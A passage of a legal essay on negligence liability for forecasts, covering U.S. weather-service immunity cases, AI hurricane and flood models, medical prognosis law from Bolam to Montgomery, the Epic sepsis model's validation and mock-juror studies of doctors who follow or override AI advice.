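Aldrich first addressed the trial judge's argument from reliance, which was that the government had to prepare its forecasts with care because it offered them for fishermen to use and knew that fishermen used them. Aldrich replied that every public service is meant for somebody to use. If use were enough to create a duty, the exception would protect the government only against people who did not use its services. The trial judge had also limited the duty to commercial fishermen, much as S&P's duty covered only the buyers of certain notes. Aldrich rejected that limit because amateur sailors listen to the same broadcasts and may need them more.

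He also called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability". The buoy was only one input to the government's public forecast. If a court could fault the government over one buoy, it could also fault it for having too few buoys, too few staff or outdated computers.

Finally, forecasts are often wrong. If even a small proportion of the people harmed could find an expert to persuade a judge that the government should have done better, the cost to the treasury would be "both unlimited and intolerable".

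The argument about uncertainty is the weakest of these on the facts, because the difficulty of predicting weather does not explain why a known gap in the data lasted more than ten weeks. The argument about cost is overstated, since a claimant would still have to prove carelessness, but it has some force. Zlydenko and Cohen found that the service's flash flood warnings miss most recorded floods, and after each miss an expert could probably name an instrument that would have helped. The strongest argument is that somebody has to decide how much to spend on forecasting, and Congress gave that decision to itself and the agency.

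The fishermen's families also complained that the government never told mariners it had stopped using the buoy's wind data. Aldrich answered that the service's policy of not announcing changes to the data behind its forecasts was a protected choice too. Hiding a serious weakness in the basis for an opinion was among the best grounds for liability in the credit rating cases, but it may not be a ground at all against a federal weather service.

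### The lighthouse that went dark

The families relied on a Supreme Court decision about a lighthouse. In October 1951 a tug towing a barge of fertiliser ran aground on Chandeleur Island, off Louisiana, and seawater caused $62,659.70 of damage to the cargo. The light on the island had gone out. The owners alleged that the Coast Guard had not inspected the light properly, had not checked it for more than three weeks and had not warned that it was out.

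In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the court allowed the claim by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse. But once it had done so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working, and to repair it or warn people if it failed.

Aldrich distinguished the two cases by what the government had told people. Official lists told sailors to expect a light on Chandeleur Island, so a dark lighthouse was in effect a false statement about the present. Nobody had told the fishermen that the buoy was working. The government had given them a poor forecast, but it had not created the storm.

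The distinction is sound, but *Indian Towing* is weaker support for it than it seems, because the government had conceded that the discretionary function exception did not apply to the lighthouse. Judges also disagreed about how broadly the decision applied. In 1985 another federal appeal court held that once the Coast Guard marks a sunken wreck with a buoy, it must mark the wreck adequately, even if that takes two or three buoys. Aldrich thought that court had misunderstood *Indian Towing*.

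Judge Kaufman (1967) drew the same line within weather information in *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines Inc*. On 30 November 1962 an Eastern Air Lines flight approached New York's Idlewild airport in fog. An air traffic controller told the crew that visibility was one mile, although a colleague had announced more than a minute earlier that it had fallen to three quarters of a mile. The crew received no further weather report, and the plane crashed about 12 minutes later, killing 25 people. The court found both the airline and the government liable. Kaufman compared the outdated report to the unlit lighthouse. Setting up air traffic control was a policy choice, but the controllers' manual required them to report changes "as necessary", and the controller had no discretion to ignore that requirement. Kaufman also refused to apply the misrepresentation exception, because doing so would let the government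 escape liability for any operational mistake that involved communication.

Passing on a finished forecast can also be an operational task. In *Chanon v. United States* (1972), which concerned two seamen who died in bad weather, a federal court in Texas held that the government had no duty to broadcast forecasts directly to the seamen, but did have a duty to take care in forwarding forecasts to commercial radio stations. The court found that the forecasts had gone out and were reasonably accurate.

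A public flood service might show on one screen that the river is 150 cm below the danger mark and that the chance of a flood tonight is 5%. The river level is a measurement, so a claim that the service carelessly showed yesterday's reading as today's would resemble *Ingham*. The 5% is a prediction, so a claim that it should have been 20% would resemble *Brown*.

### Wording, silence and fixed rules

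The exception also covers how a service describes a danger. Hurricane Audrey killed more than 400 people in Louisiana on 27 June 1957, including Whitney Bartie's wife and five children. The Weather Bureau, as the service was then called, had correctly predicted where the storm would strike, but the evening before, it still expected the centre to arrive late the next day. Many people planned to leave in the morning. The storm sped up overnight. Water reached the Barties' house before dawn, and the centre came ashore at about 9 a.m.

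In *Bartie v. United States* (1963), Judge Hunter found no negligence in the forecasting of Hurricane Audrey, and an expert considered the forecasts as accurate as anyone could expect. The expert testified that forecasts of a hurricane's position a day ahead were typically wrong by 100 to 120 miles. Audrey was moving at 10 to 15 miles an hour, so an error of 120 miles could change its arrival time by 8 to 12 hours, roughly the difference between Thursday night and Thursday morning. On this evidence, the arrival time was much less certain than "late Thursday" suggested. A forecast that gave the chance of the storm arriving by breakfast might have led some families to leave on Wednesday.

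The wording also caused confusion. The bureau advised people in "low exposed places" to move to higher ground, but residents on coastal ridges a few feet above the marsh thought they were already there. A local broadcast that the bureau did not control told viewers they could rest well that night. Hunter acknowledged that the warnings as people received them had not conveyed the urgency, and he wanted future ones to be more explicit. He nevertheless held that the warnings' content and wording were discretionary, and that the misrepresentation exception also barred the claim. An American official in De Bernardinis's position would be much harder to sue for damages than De Bernardinis was to prosecute in Italy.

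A decision not to warn can also be discretionary. In May 1998, Cirelda Monzon drowned at a Florida beach while trying to rescue her daughter from a rip current. The weather service was testing a computer model of rip currents with the county's beach patrol, and that day an employee told the patrol that the model suggested more were coming. Nobody told Monzon, and the patrol received its first distress call about ten minutes later. In *Monzon v. United States* (2001), the Eleventh Circuit dismissed her husband's claim because no rule required a warning and warning decisions involve policy. The court cited the cost of warning individual bathers and the service's aim of avoiding too many false alarms.

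A fixed rule can remove the protection, but only if its conditions are met. In 2003 a small plane crashed in Georgia, killing both pilots. Its insurers blamed severe clear-air turbulence, which the weather service had not forecast. Under the service's own instructions, it "will" warn pilots when severe turbulence is occurring or expected. The court in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* (2009) accepted that the service had no choice about issuing a warning once its meteorologists had identified severe turbulence. But identifying it required judgement, and the meteorologists had not identified any. When the insurers tried to appeal, Kagan, West and colleagues (2009) argued for the government that the duty to warn had never arisen.

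Oddly, this reasoning exposes the government to a claim when a meteorologist recognises the danger and forgets to send the warning, but not when the meteorologist carelessly fails to recognise it.

### The Texas floods

The same arguments followed the deadly floods in Texas in July 2025. State and local officials blamed the National Weather Service's forecasts, and critics of the Trump administration blamed its cuts to the service, according to Common Dreams' *As Flood Deaths Rise, Texas Officials Blast Faulty Forecast* (2025). Even if they made the forecasts worse, the exception would apply most strongly to a claim based on the cuts, because *Brown* leaves decisions about staffing and budgets to Congress and the agency.

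Families can still sue whoever was responsible for the victims' safety. In November 2026, the parents of Mary Grace Baker, an eight-year-old who drowned at Camp Mystic, a summer camp, sued its operators for gross negligence (Kite, 2026, *Parents of 8-year-old girl killed in Camp Mystic flood*). If the 5% forecast in the earlier example had come from a federal service, the forecaster would probably be immune, so the camper's claim would be against the operator who relied on the forecast.

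### When the forecaster is a private firm

In 1997 Charles Cobb watched The Weather Channel, which had not predicted bad weather, and then went out on a friend's boat in Florida. A storm threw him overboard and he drowned. His estate sued the channel for $10 million. In *Brandt v. Weather Channel, Inc*, Judge Paine (1999) dismissed the claim and declined to create a "forecaster's duty". He reasoned that a duty to every viewer could cover farmers, builders pouring concrete and families planning a day at the beach, and could even extend to traffic reports. He also found that it would discourage speech protected by the First Amendment, and that Cobb had no contract with the channel.

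Paine quoted *Brown* on the unreliability of forecasts, but *Brown* also applied a statute that protects the government. No such statute protects a television company, so Aldrich's reasons have to justify the same result without it.

His points about reliance and unlimited liability still help a broadcaster, since courts applying ordinary negligence law are also reluctant to recognise a duty to an indefinite public. They give little help to a firm that sells forecasts to named clients, because it knows who relies on it, can charge for the risk and can refuse a customer. The uncertainty of forecasting is a poor reason to deny any duty of care, because a court can examine how the firm prepared the forecast. *A Forecast on Suing the Weatherman* (2012), a post on a law blog, gives the example of a careless forecaster who enters a temperature of 50 degrees as 500.

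The same post discusses whether forecasters will remain free from liability as accuracy improves. It cites *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the 1932 British case that founded the modern law of negligence, in which a drinks manufacturer also believed he owed consumers no duty. Greater accuracy weakens the argument from uncertainty, but it does not shrink the audience. Broadcasters may therefore keep their protection long after firms with paying clients can no longer use the weather's unpredictability as an excuse.

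In *Bad Weather?*, Klein and Pielke (2002) found no published American decision on whether a private weather firm is liable to a client for an inaccurate forecast. In the nearest case, traders accused the firm Freese-Notis of issuing false forecasts of cold in Florida's orange groves to move the price of orange juice futures. The court thought the accusation made no economic sense, since the firm made its money by selling accurate forecasts and had no apparent stake in the price. Rating agencies that are paid by the issuers they rate could not make that argument as easily.

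Klein and Pielke expected courts to ask whether a private forecasting firm had used the skill and care normal among meteorologists. If such a firm had sold storm forecasts to the *Sea Fever* and the *Fairwind*, knowing that it had no reliable wind data from Georges Bank, it could not argue that Congress had set its budget, or that it was entitled not to tell its customers that the data was missing. A court would probably hear the families' claim, but they would still have to prove carelessness and causation.

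A contract can make a claim against a forecaster easier or harder. Baum, in *Legal Implications of Forecasting*, mentions a company that was liable for failing to supply the forecasts and warnings its contract specified. Such a promise is easier to enforce than a promise to be right, because a log records whether the warning went out. Contracts can also limit a forecaster's liability for ordinary negligence. Klein and Pielke explain that American courts interpret these limits narrowly, and that some states allow a cap on damages but not a complete exclusion. Pielke (2012) quotes Klein and Pielke's warning that advertising with inflated claims of accuracy increases a firm's exposure to liability.

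Private weather firms cover much of the remaining risk with insurance. According to the National Research Council's *Fair Weather* (2003), they need it even when they pass on government information, and many buy a policy that covers defects in their meteorologists' work. The council concluded that liability was not a barrier to private weather services. Michael Smith, who ran the forecasting company WeatherData, was less confident. He told Klein that profit margins in the industry were too low to pay for legal defences, let alone damages.

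### AI models in official forecasts

Public weather services now use private companies' models. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as accurately.

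If the center's forecasters overrule a correct prediction from the model and a town has no time to evacuate, a claim that they should have followed the model would almost certainly fail. *Brown* listed "more advanced computers" among the things courts may not require. Choosing a model means weighing its cost, its record and its false alarms. Deciding how far to trust it on a particular day is the kind of judgement that *United States Aviation Underwriters* protected. *Monzon* suggests that the center has no duty to tell the public even when an experimental model has detected the danger.

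Automation could still narrow the immunity. Suppose an agency's manual requires a flood warning whenever the model gives a probability above 10%, and the model gives 15% but no warning goes out. The duty to warn would depend on the logged probability, not on a meteorologist's judgement as in the turbulence case. The employee on duty would have nothing to decide, so the failure would look like the controller's in *Ingham*. The agency's choices of model and threshold would remain protected. The agency could also keep its immunity by telling staff to "consider" a warning above 10%, though that would make the warnings less dependable.

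Faulty data would be a harder case. Carelessly feeding the model old measurements seems as operational a mistake as leaving a loose connection in a lighthouse. But Aldrich included errors in processing data among the matters that courts should leave alone, so a judge who followed *Brown* closely might protect the forecast.

The company that supplies the model does not automatically share the government's immunity. The exception covers "a federal agency or an employee of the Government", and a supplier is neither. The Supreme Court recognised a related defence for some contractors in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a case about a military helicopter. It protects a manufacturer when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that designs and trains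 a weather model for its own purposes, and then lets an agency use it, would struggle to show that the government specified the design.

Such a company may not need immunity, because residents rely on the agency's forecast and the agency decides how to use the model's output. A claimant would have to show that the company owed a duty to people who never dealt with it or saw its numbers. When the company publishes forecasts itself, as Google does on Flood Hub, the public can see them directly. But a member of the public who checks the website is still in much the same position as Cobb watching television.

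## What counts as a careful forecast: medical prognosis

A doctor who tells a patient how long they are likely to live knows who will rely on the forecast and clearly owes that person a duty of care. In cases about prognosis, the forecast of how an illness will develop, the parties therefore rarely dispute this duty, the lack of which protects broadcasters. These cases depend mainly on whether the doctor took enough care, a question courts have answered far more often for doctors than for meteorologists or software developers.

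### The standard of other doctors

In 1954 John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital. His doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Some psychiatrists always gave one, while others thought the drug had its own risks. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice that responsible colleagues accept is not negligent "merely because there is a body of opinion that takes a contrary view". Bolam received no compensation, according to *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims. Lawyers call McNair's rule the Bolam test, though *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) traces it through more than a hundred years of cases.

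Suppose competent oncologists who read the same file would put a patient's chance of surviving two years at anything from 20% to 40%. A doctor who says 35% has met the standard, and one who says 80% has probably fallen below it, whether or not the patient survives. In *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an error of clinical judgement can be negligent. The test is whether a competent doctor taking ordinary care could have made the same error.

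The Bolam test lets the profession set its own standard, and *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited that power. Two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was in hospital with croup when he twice went pale and struggled to breathe. The senior doctor on call did not come, and Patrick later suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage. The hospital argued that the doctor would not have inserted a breathing tube even if she had come, and expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords accepted the hospital's expert evidence, but held that a judge may reject professional opinion that is not "reasonable or responsible" (quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*). The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a logically defensible conclusion. Judges seldom reject expert opinion for failing this test.

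American courts have traditionally asked whether a doctor used the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have, but courts in some states now ask what a "reasonable physician" would have done (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Juries usually decide after hearing experts from each side.

### Prognoses that were too grim or too hopeful

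In 2009 a doctor at a federal veterans' hospital in Montana told Mark Templin that he had brain cancer and a few months to live. Insurance Journal (2013) reports that he left his job, sold his truck, celebrated what he thought was his last birthday, paid for his funeral in advance and thought about suicide. He had actually had several small strokes. He sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act and won nearly $60,000 (*Templin v. USA*, US District Court for the District of Montana, 2013). The lobster fishermen's families lost under the same Act because it exempts the government's policy choices, but that exemption does not cover a diagnosis.

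Juries and judges elsewhere have awarded more. Before the pathology results had arrived, Wendell Strout's doctor told him that he had advanced pancreatic cancer and "faced certain death". He had a more treatable lymphoma. According to Insurance Journal's *Maine Cancer Patient Gets $200K for Misdiagnosis* (2013), he was still alive over four years later, when a jury awarded him $200,000. Éducaloi's *$278,000 for a Wrong Medical Diagnosis* describes a Montreal woman who had four months of chemotherapy for a terminal brain tumour before tests revealed treatable aneurysms.

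All three patients could prove a false diagnosis, which is a mistake about the present, so they did not have to show that anyone had misjudged a probability. If Strout had in fact had advanced pancreatic cancer and still lived four years, his survival would have refuted "certain death" but would have been very weak evidence of carelessness.

Claims about false hope are harder to win. A commentary on KevinMD (2014), a medical website, discusses a terminally ill patient, Marge, who believes her doctor hid how bad her outlook was. A patient may be able to claim for loss of chance if false hope delays an effective treatment, but Marge cannot, because her cancer treatment was good. She instead lost the opportunity to choose how to spend the time she had. The doctor will reply that she spent it happily with her family and her work, and that she seemed to want only good news.

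### Whether doctors must volunteer the odds

A doctor can make a careful estimate without telling the patient. The leading American case on such nondisclosure is the California Supreme Court's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993). In July 1980, a surgeon removing Miklos Arato's kidney found a cancer in the tail of his pancreas and cut it out. His oncologists recommended chemotherapy and radiation, which were unproven in cases like his. They testified that they had told him that most people with pancreatic cancer die of it and that a recurrence would be incurable. They did not give him survival figures. He died a year after the operation.

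Arato had ticked a box on a form saying he wished to know the truth about his condition, but the doctors said that neither he nor his wife asked about his life expectancy in more than 70 visits. His family argued that only 5% to 10% of such patients live five years. They said that if he had known this, he would have refused a gruelling treatment and put his affairs in order, and they would have avoided large business and tax losses. The jury sided with the doctors.

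The court upheld the verdict and declined to require doctors to disclose any particular statistic. A doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant in deciding on the treatment, and a jury should apply that test to the whole conversation. The court held that doctors must always disclose serious risks of treatment, but that the duty to give survival figures depends partly on what other skilled doctors would have said, so experts may testify about it. It also held that the duty to disclose does not extend to a patient's finances.

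The court called statistics from groups of patients "inherently unreliable" as a guide to one person, which is a weak reason for not requiring doctors to disclose them. Arato's doctors had grounds to think his chances were better than average, since the surgeon had found the tumour early, in a less deadly position, and had removed it with a clear margin. But they could have reflected that by giving him a higher number. This is the reference class problem again, and the court's reason is weaker still when a model calculates survival from a patient's own scans and test results. The court's other reason, that a doctor may respond to signs of how much a patient wants to hear, does not depend on how good the forecast is. The family would also have struggled to show that the figures mattered to Arato. In March 1981 he read in the *Los Angeles Times* that only 1% of men with pancreatic cancer live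 five years. He raised the article with his oncologists, carried on with chemotherapy and, it seems, left his business arrangements as they were.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped applying the Bolam test to the disclosure of risk. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, and the babies of diabetic mothers have a 9% to 10% chance of their shoulders sticking during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her this, because lasting injury to the baby was much rarer and she thought most women who were told would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor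 should realise that this particular patient would.

The court added that whether a risk is material depends on how bad the outcome would be, what the alternatives are and what the patient cares about, as well as how likely it is. Under the cost-loss rule, patients have different warning thresholds, and a doctor who withholds a risk as too small to mention has applied the doctor's threshold instead of the patient's. *Montgomery* concerned the risks of giving birth, but an English doctor would probably also have to offer survival odds if they bear on a choice between treatments, unless the patient does not want to know.

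### How accurate doctors are

If the law compares a doctor's prognosis with those of other doctors, the accuracy of other doctors' prognoses matters. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to five hospice programmes in Chicago and asked how long each patient had to live. The doctors gave their best guesses to the researchers, not to the patients, so tact should not have affected the guesses. The researchers could compare the guess with the date of death for 468 patients. They counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as the doctor had said. Of the predictions, 20% were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic.

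The 20% accuracy rate is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks. Suppose that the same fraction of surviving terminally ill patients dies each week. A forecaster who knew that fraction and always predicted the true median survival time would be "accurate" by this measure for only 23% of patients, and no other single prediction could be accurate for more than about 25%. But that forecaster's errors would be split fairly evenly, with 37% of predictions too optimistic and 40% too pessimistic. Almost four in five of the doctors' errors were in the same direction, so their forecasts were biased.

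On average, the doctors' predictions were 5.3 times the actual survival. Patients who died within days pushed that average up, because a prediction of 60 days for someone who lives for three is 20 times too long. The medians are less extreme. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) lists them as 77 days predicted and 24 days lived. The review collected 4,511 such estimates from 17 studies, most of which found overestimates, though in one the doctors' median was 86 days too short.

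Doctors do better when researchers ask for probabilities. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues asked oncologists in Sydney to estimate, for each of 102 patients with incurable cancer, how long the worst-off 10% of similar patients would live, how long half would live, and how long the best-off 10% would live. The estimates were well calibrated; for example, 10% of the patients died sooner than the worst-case figure. In SUPPORT, a large American study, doctors estimated each patient's chance of surviving two and six months. CancerNetwork reports that their answers showed no clear bias in either direction when compared with a statistical model's. The patients in these studies were different from those in Chicago, so the form of the question may not fully explain the better results. Still, the evidence supports a forecast of "probably between three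 months and two years" better than one of "about a year".

Software has done somewhat better than the Chicago doctors. *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network* (2019) trained a model on the records of patients who had died and tested it with a similar 33% margin. When the model could use doctors' written notes, it was right for 29% of patients. It was also much less prone to overestimating survival. The comparison slightly favors the model, because its developers chose only patients whose deaths were already on record.

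If most competent doctors overestimate survival, the Bolam test protects a doctor who does the same. Under *Bolitho*, a judge could reject that defence by asking why the profession has not corrected for its optimism despite decades of published evidence. The decided cases give doctors little reason to make that correction. Patients who outlive a grim prognosis can sue over a false diagnosis, but when a doctor makes the more common error of overestimating survival, the patient has died and the harm is hard to identify.

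### The Epic sepsis model

A shared method can also be bad when it comes from software. Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic records software for hospitals, released a tool in 2018 that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before outside researchers had published much about how well it worked.

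*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The usual measure for such tools is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not promptly given them antibiotics.

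One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the doctors knew. A hospital that read only Epic's figure would not have learned how well the tool could warn nurses of sepsis that doctors did not already suspect.

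Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

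False alarms remain the main problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 when it scored the new version once per hospital stay, but only 0.62 when it scored each prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses see individual alerts, so the lower figure is closer to their experience. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) found that the results also depend on how researchers define sepsis. Sepsis is not a special case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that five of Epic's prediction tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

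### Using a risk estimate with care

These results suggest that a careful hospital would test such a tool on its own patients before turning it on, because it cannot find the right cut-off score any other way. Wong and colleagues found that the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases at a cut-off of 14 at Michigan, but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed many more patients, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's. An individual doctor can hardly be at fault for not having done this testing.

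Yet Wong and colleagues also note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without such a test. Under *Bolam*, that common practice might be a defence. *Bolitho* weakens the defence, because the test uses records the hospital already has and strong published evidence supports it. The American precedent is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they carried no working radios and missed the forecasts warning of it. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. American courts have traditionally deferred to custom in medicine more than Hand did in that case, though less so in states that use the "reasonable physician" standard.

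A doctor or nurse using the tool has to know its blind spots. The new Epic model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour if blood count results aren't available yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into that gap. A clinician therefore can't take the lack of an alert during that time as a sign that the patient is safe.

With 24 false alerts for each true one, an alert means roughly a 4% chance of sepsis. That is enough to justify a few minutes at the bedside but perhaps not a course of powerful antibiotics. A nurse who examines the patient, finds another cause for the fast pulse and gives no treatment has probably acted with care, even if the patient turns out to have sepsis. Ignoring the alert without examining the patient is much harder to defend. The best reason to override an alert is information that the model lacks, such as that the patient has just climbed the stairs.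 Having known the patient for a long time is a weaker reason, since Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who had known their patients longer made worse predictions.

A clinician may also be at fault for not using a tool. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) predicts that this risk will grow as accurate tools become standard. Doctors are aware that they could be sued whether or not they follow a tool's recommendation. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview study about psychiatry, some worried about acting against a recommendation, while one thought a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be to blame if the patient died by suicide.

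### What mock jurors blame

Experiments give some idea of how jurors would treat such doctors. Tobia and colleagues had about 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, the doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 for *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They added Germans, including 248 doctors, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by what the doctor did.

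| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. These jurors were more inclined to punish doctors for ignoring unusual advice from a machine than for following it, the opposite of what legal scholars had feared from malpractice law. Both effects were much smaller in 2023, at 0.42 points for following the AI's advice and 0.29 for giving the standard dose. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since the later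 participants had to imagine themselves deciding a lawsuit. Every group gave its lowest rating to doctors who chose an unusual dose against the AI's advice.

The participants rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, heard no expert witnesses, and did not discuss the case with other jurors. The AI in the story recommends a dose, whereas many tools give only a probability and leave the decision to the doctor.

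Radiology comes closer to forecasting, because an AI flag on a scan is a fallible sign of an abnormality. In a 2025 experiment in the journal *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They blamed the radiologist more if an AI system had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Penn State reports that they were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed it than when the AI had detected it. Participants who were told how often the AI was wrong judged radiologists who had disagreed with it less harshly, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

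The error rate should have that influence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a brain bleed, and an AI system flags 45 of them along with 95 healthy scans. Only 32% of its flags are right, so a radiologist who dismisses one is usually correct. Jurors who hear only about one flag that was right will judge the radiologist by the outcome. A defendant should therefore put the tool's error rate in evidence, and so should a claimant whose doctor overrode a tool that is nearly always right.

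Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that in a 2026 follow-up, 75% of mock jurors found fault when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors were giving credit for effort. That fits negligence law, under which liability depends on conduct, but a second reading takes time that AI was supposed to save. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

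### Discipline and certification

Professional tribunals can discipline doctors for giving patients false hope, which civil claims seldom address, because a tribunal does not need proof that the patient lost anything. Justin Stebbing, a prominent London oncologist, faced 36 charges over his treatment of 12 patients with advanced cancer. The charges included overstating life expectancy and the likely benefits of chemotherapy, and he admitted 30 of them, according to the limbic's *Oncologist faces fitness to practise decision*. The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which decides whether British doctors may keep practising, suspended him. He returned to practice nine months later (Dyer, 2022, *Leading oncologist suspended for “cavalier attitude” to treatment returns to practice*).

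BMJ's *Saviour or Sinner?* (2022) mentions that 11 of the 12 patients died within six weeks of the treatment. That alone proves little, since people with advanced cancer often die soon and somebody selected these 12 cases from a large practice. It is better evidence to compare what the doctor told patients beforehand with what the medical literature supported, which a tribunal can do even if the patient is still alive.

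Meteorologists have a weaker system than doctors. The American Meteorological Society has certified consulting meteorologists since the 1950s, and applicants need professional experience and must pass written and oral examinations. The scheme is voluntary, so a forecaster who loses the certificate can keep selling forecasts, while a doctor who is struck off must stop practising. Courts could still treat certification as evidence of the skill that is normal in the profession. AI forecasting has no profession to set such a norm, but an examiner could test an AI model more directly than any human applicant, by running it on thousands of past cases it has never seen and scoring its probabilities.

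## Proving that a better forecast would have prevented the harm

A claimant who proves that a forecast was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. This means showing that a careful forecast would have changed somebody's decision, and that the changed decision would have prevented the harm.

### Both links at the campsite

The flood tool showed 5%, and the operator evacuates at any risk above 10%. Suppose the developer had carelessly left an upstream gauge out of the tool's data. If including that gauge's readings would have raised the forecast only to 8%, the operator would still have stayed and the river would still have injured the camper, so the claim fails. If including them would have raised it to 20%, the operator would have evacuated, and the camper would have been elsewhere when the river rose. The comparison is with a tool built with reasonable care, not with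 the best tool available, so a rival product's 20% forecast that night proves little.

Few operators follow a threshold so exactly, so a court has to estimate what this one would have done. The test in English law depends on who is suing whom, as Lord Hoffmann explained in *Gregg v. Scott* (Nicholls, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2005), a House of Lords decision about a late cancer diagnosis. An operator who sues the developer over ruined caravans must show that it would probably have evacuated. Records of what it did on earlier nights above 10% are better evidence than what it says after the flood. If the camper sues the operator for never opening the forecast, the court asks what the operator, now the defendant, would have done, as it was asked about the absent doctor in *Bolitho*. The operator could not avoid liability by saying that it would have ignored a 20% warning, if ignoring it would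 also have been careless.

If the camper sues the developer, the operator who decided whether to evacuate is a third party. Courts have sometimes awarded damages for the lost chance that a third party would have acted. A camper who could show only a 40% chance that the operator would have evacuated might recover 40% of the damages. But most of those awards were for lost money, so a camper with a broken leg cannot count on one.

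In *Chester v. Afshar*, the House of Lords relaxed the rules on causation for a patient whose surgeon had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage, which then occurred (Khoury, 2005). She could show that a warning would have made her postpone the operation, but not that she would never have had it. She still won, because the surgeon owed her the warning so that she could make her own choice. A camper whose safety depended on the operator's choice rather than their own would find it hard to rely on this case.

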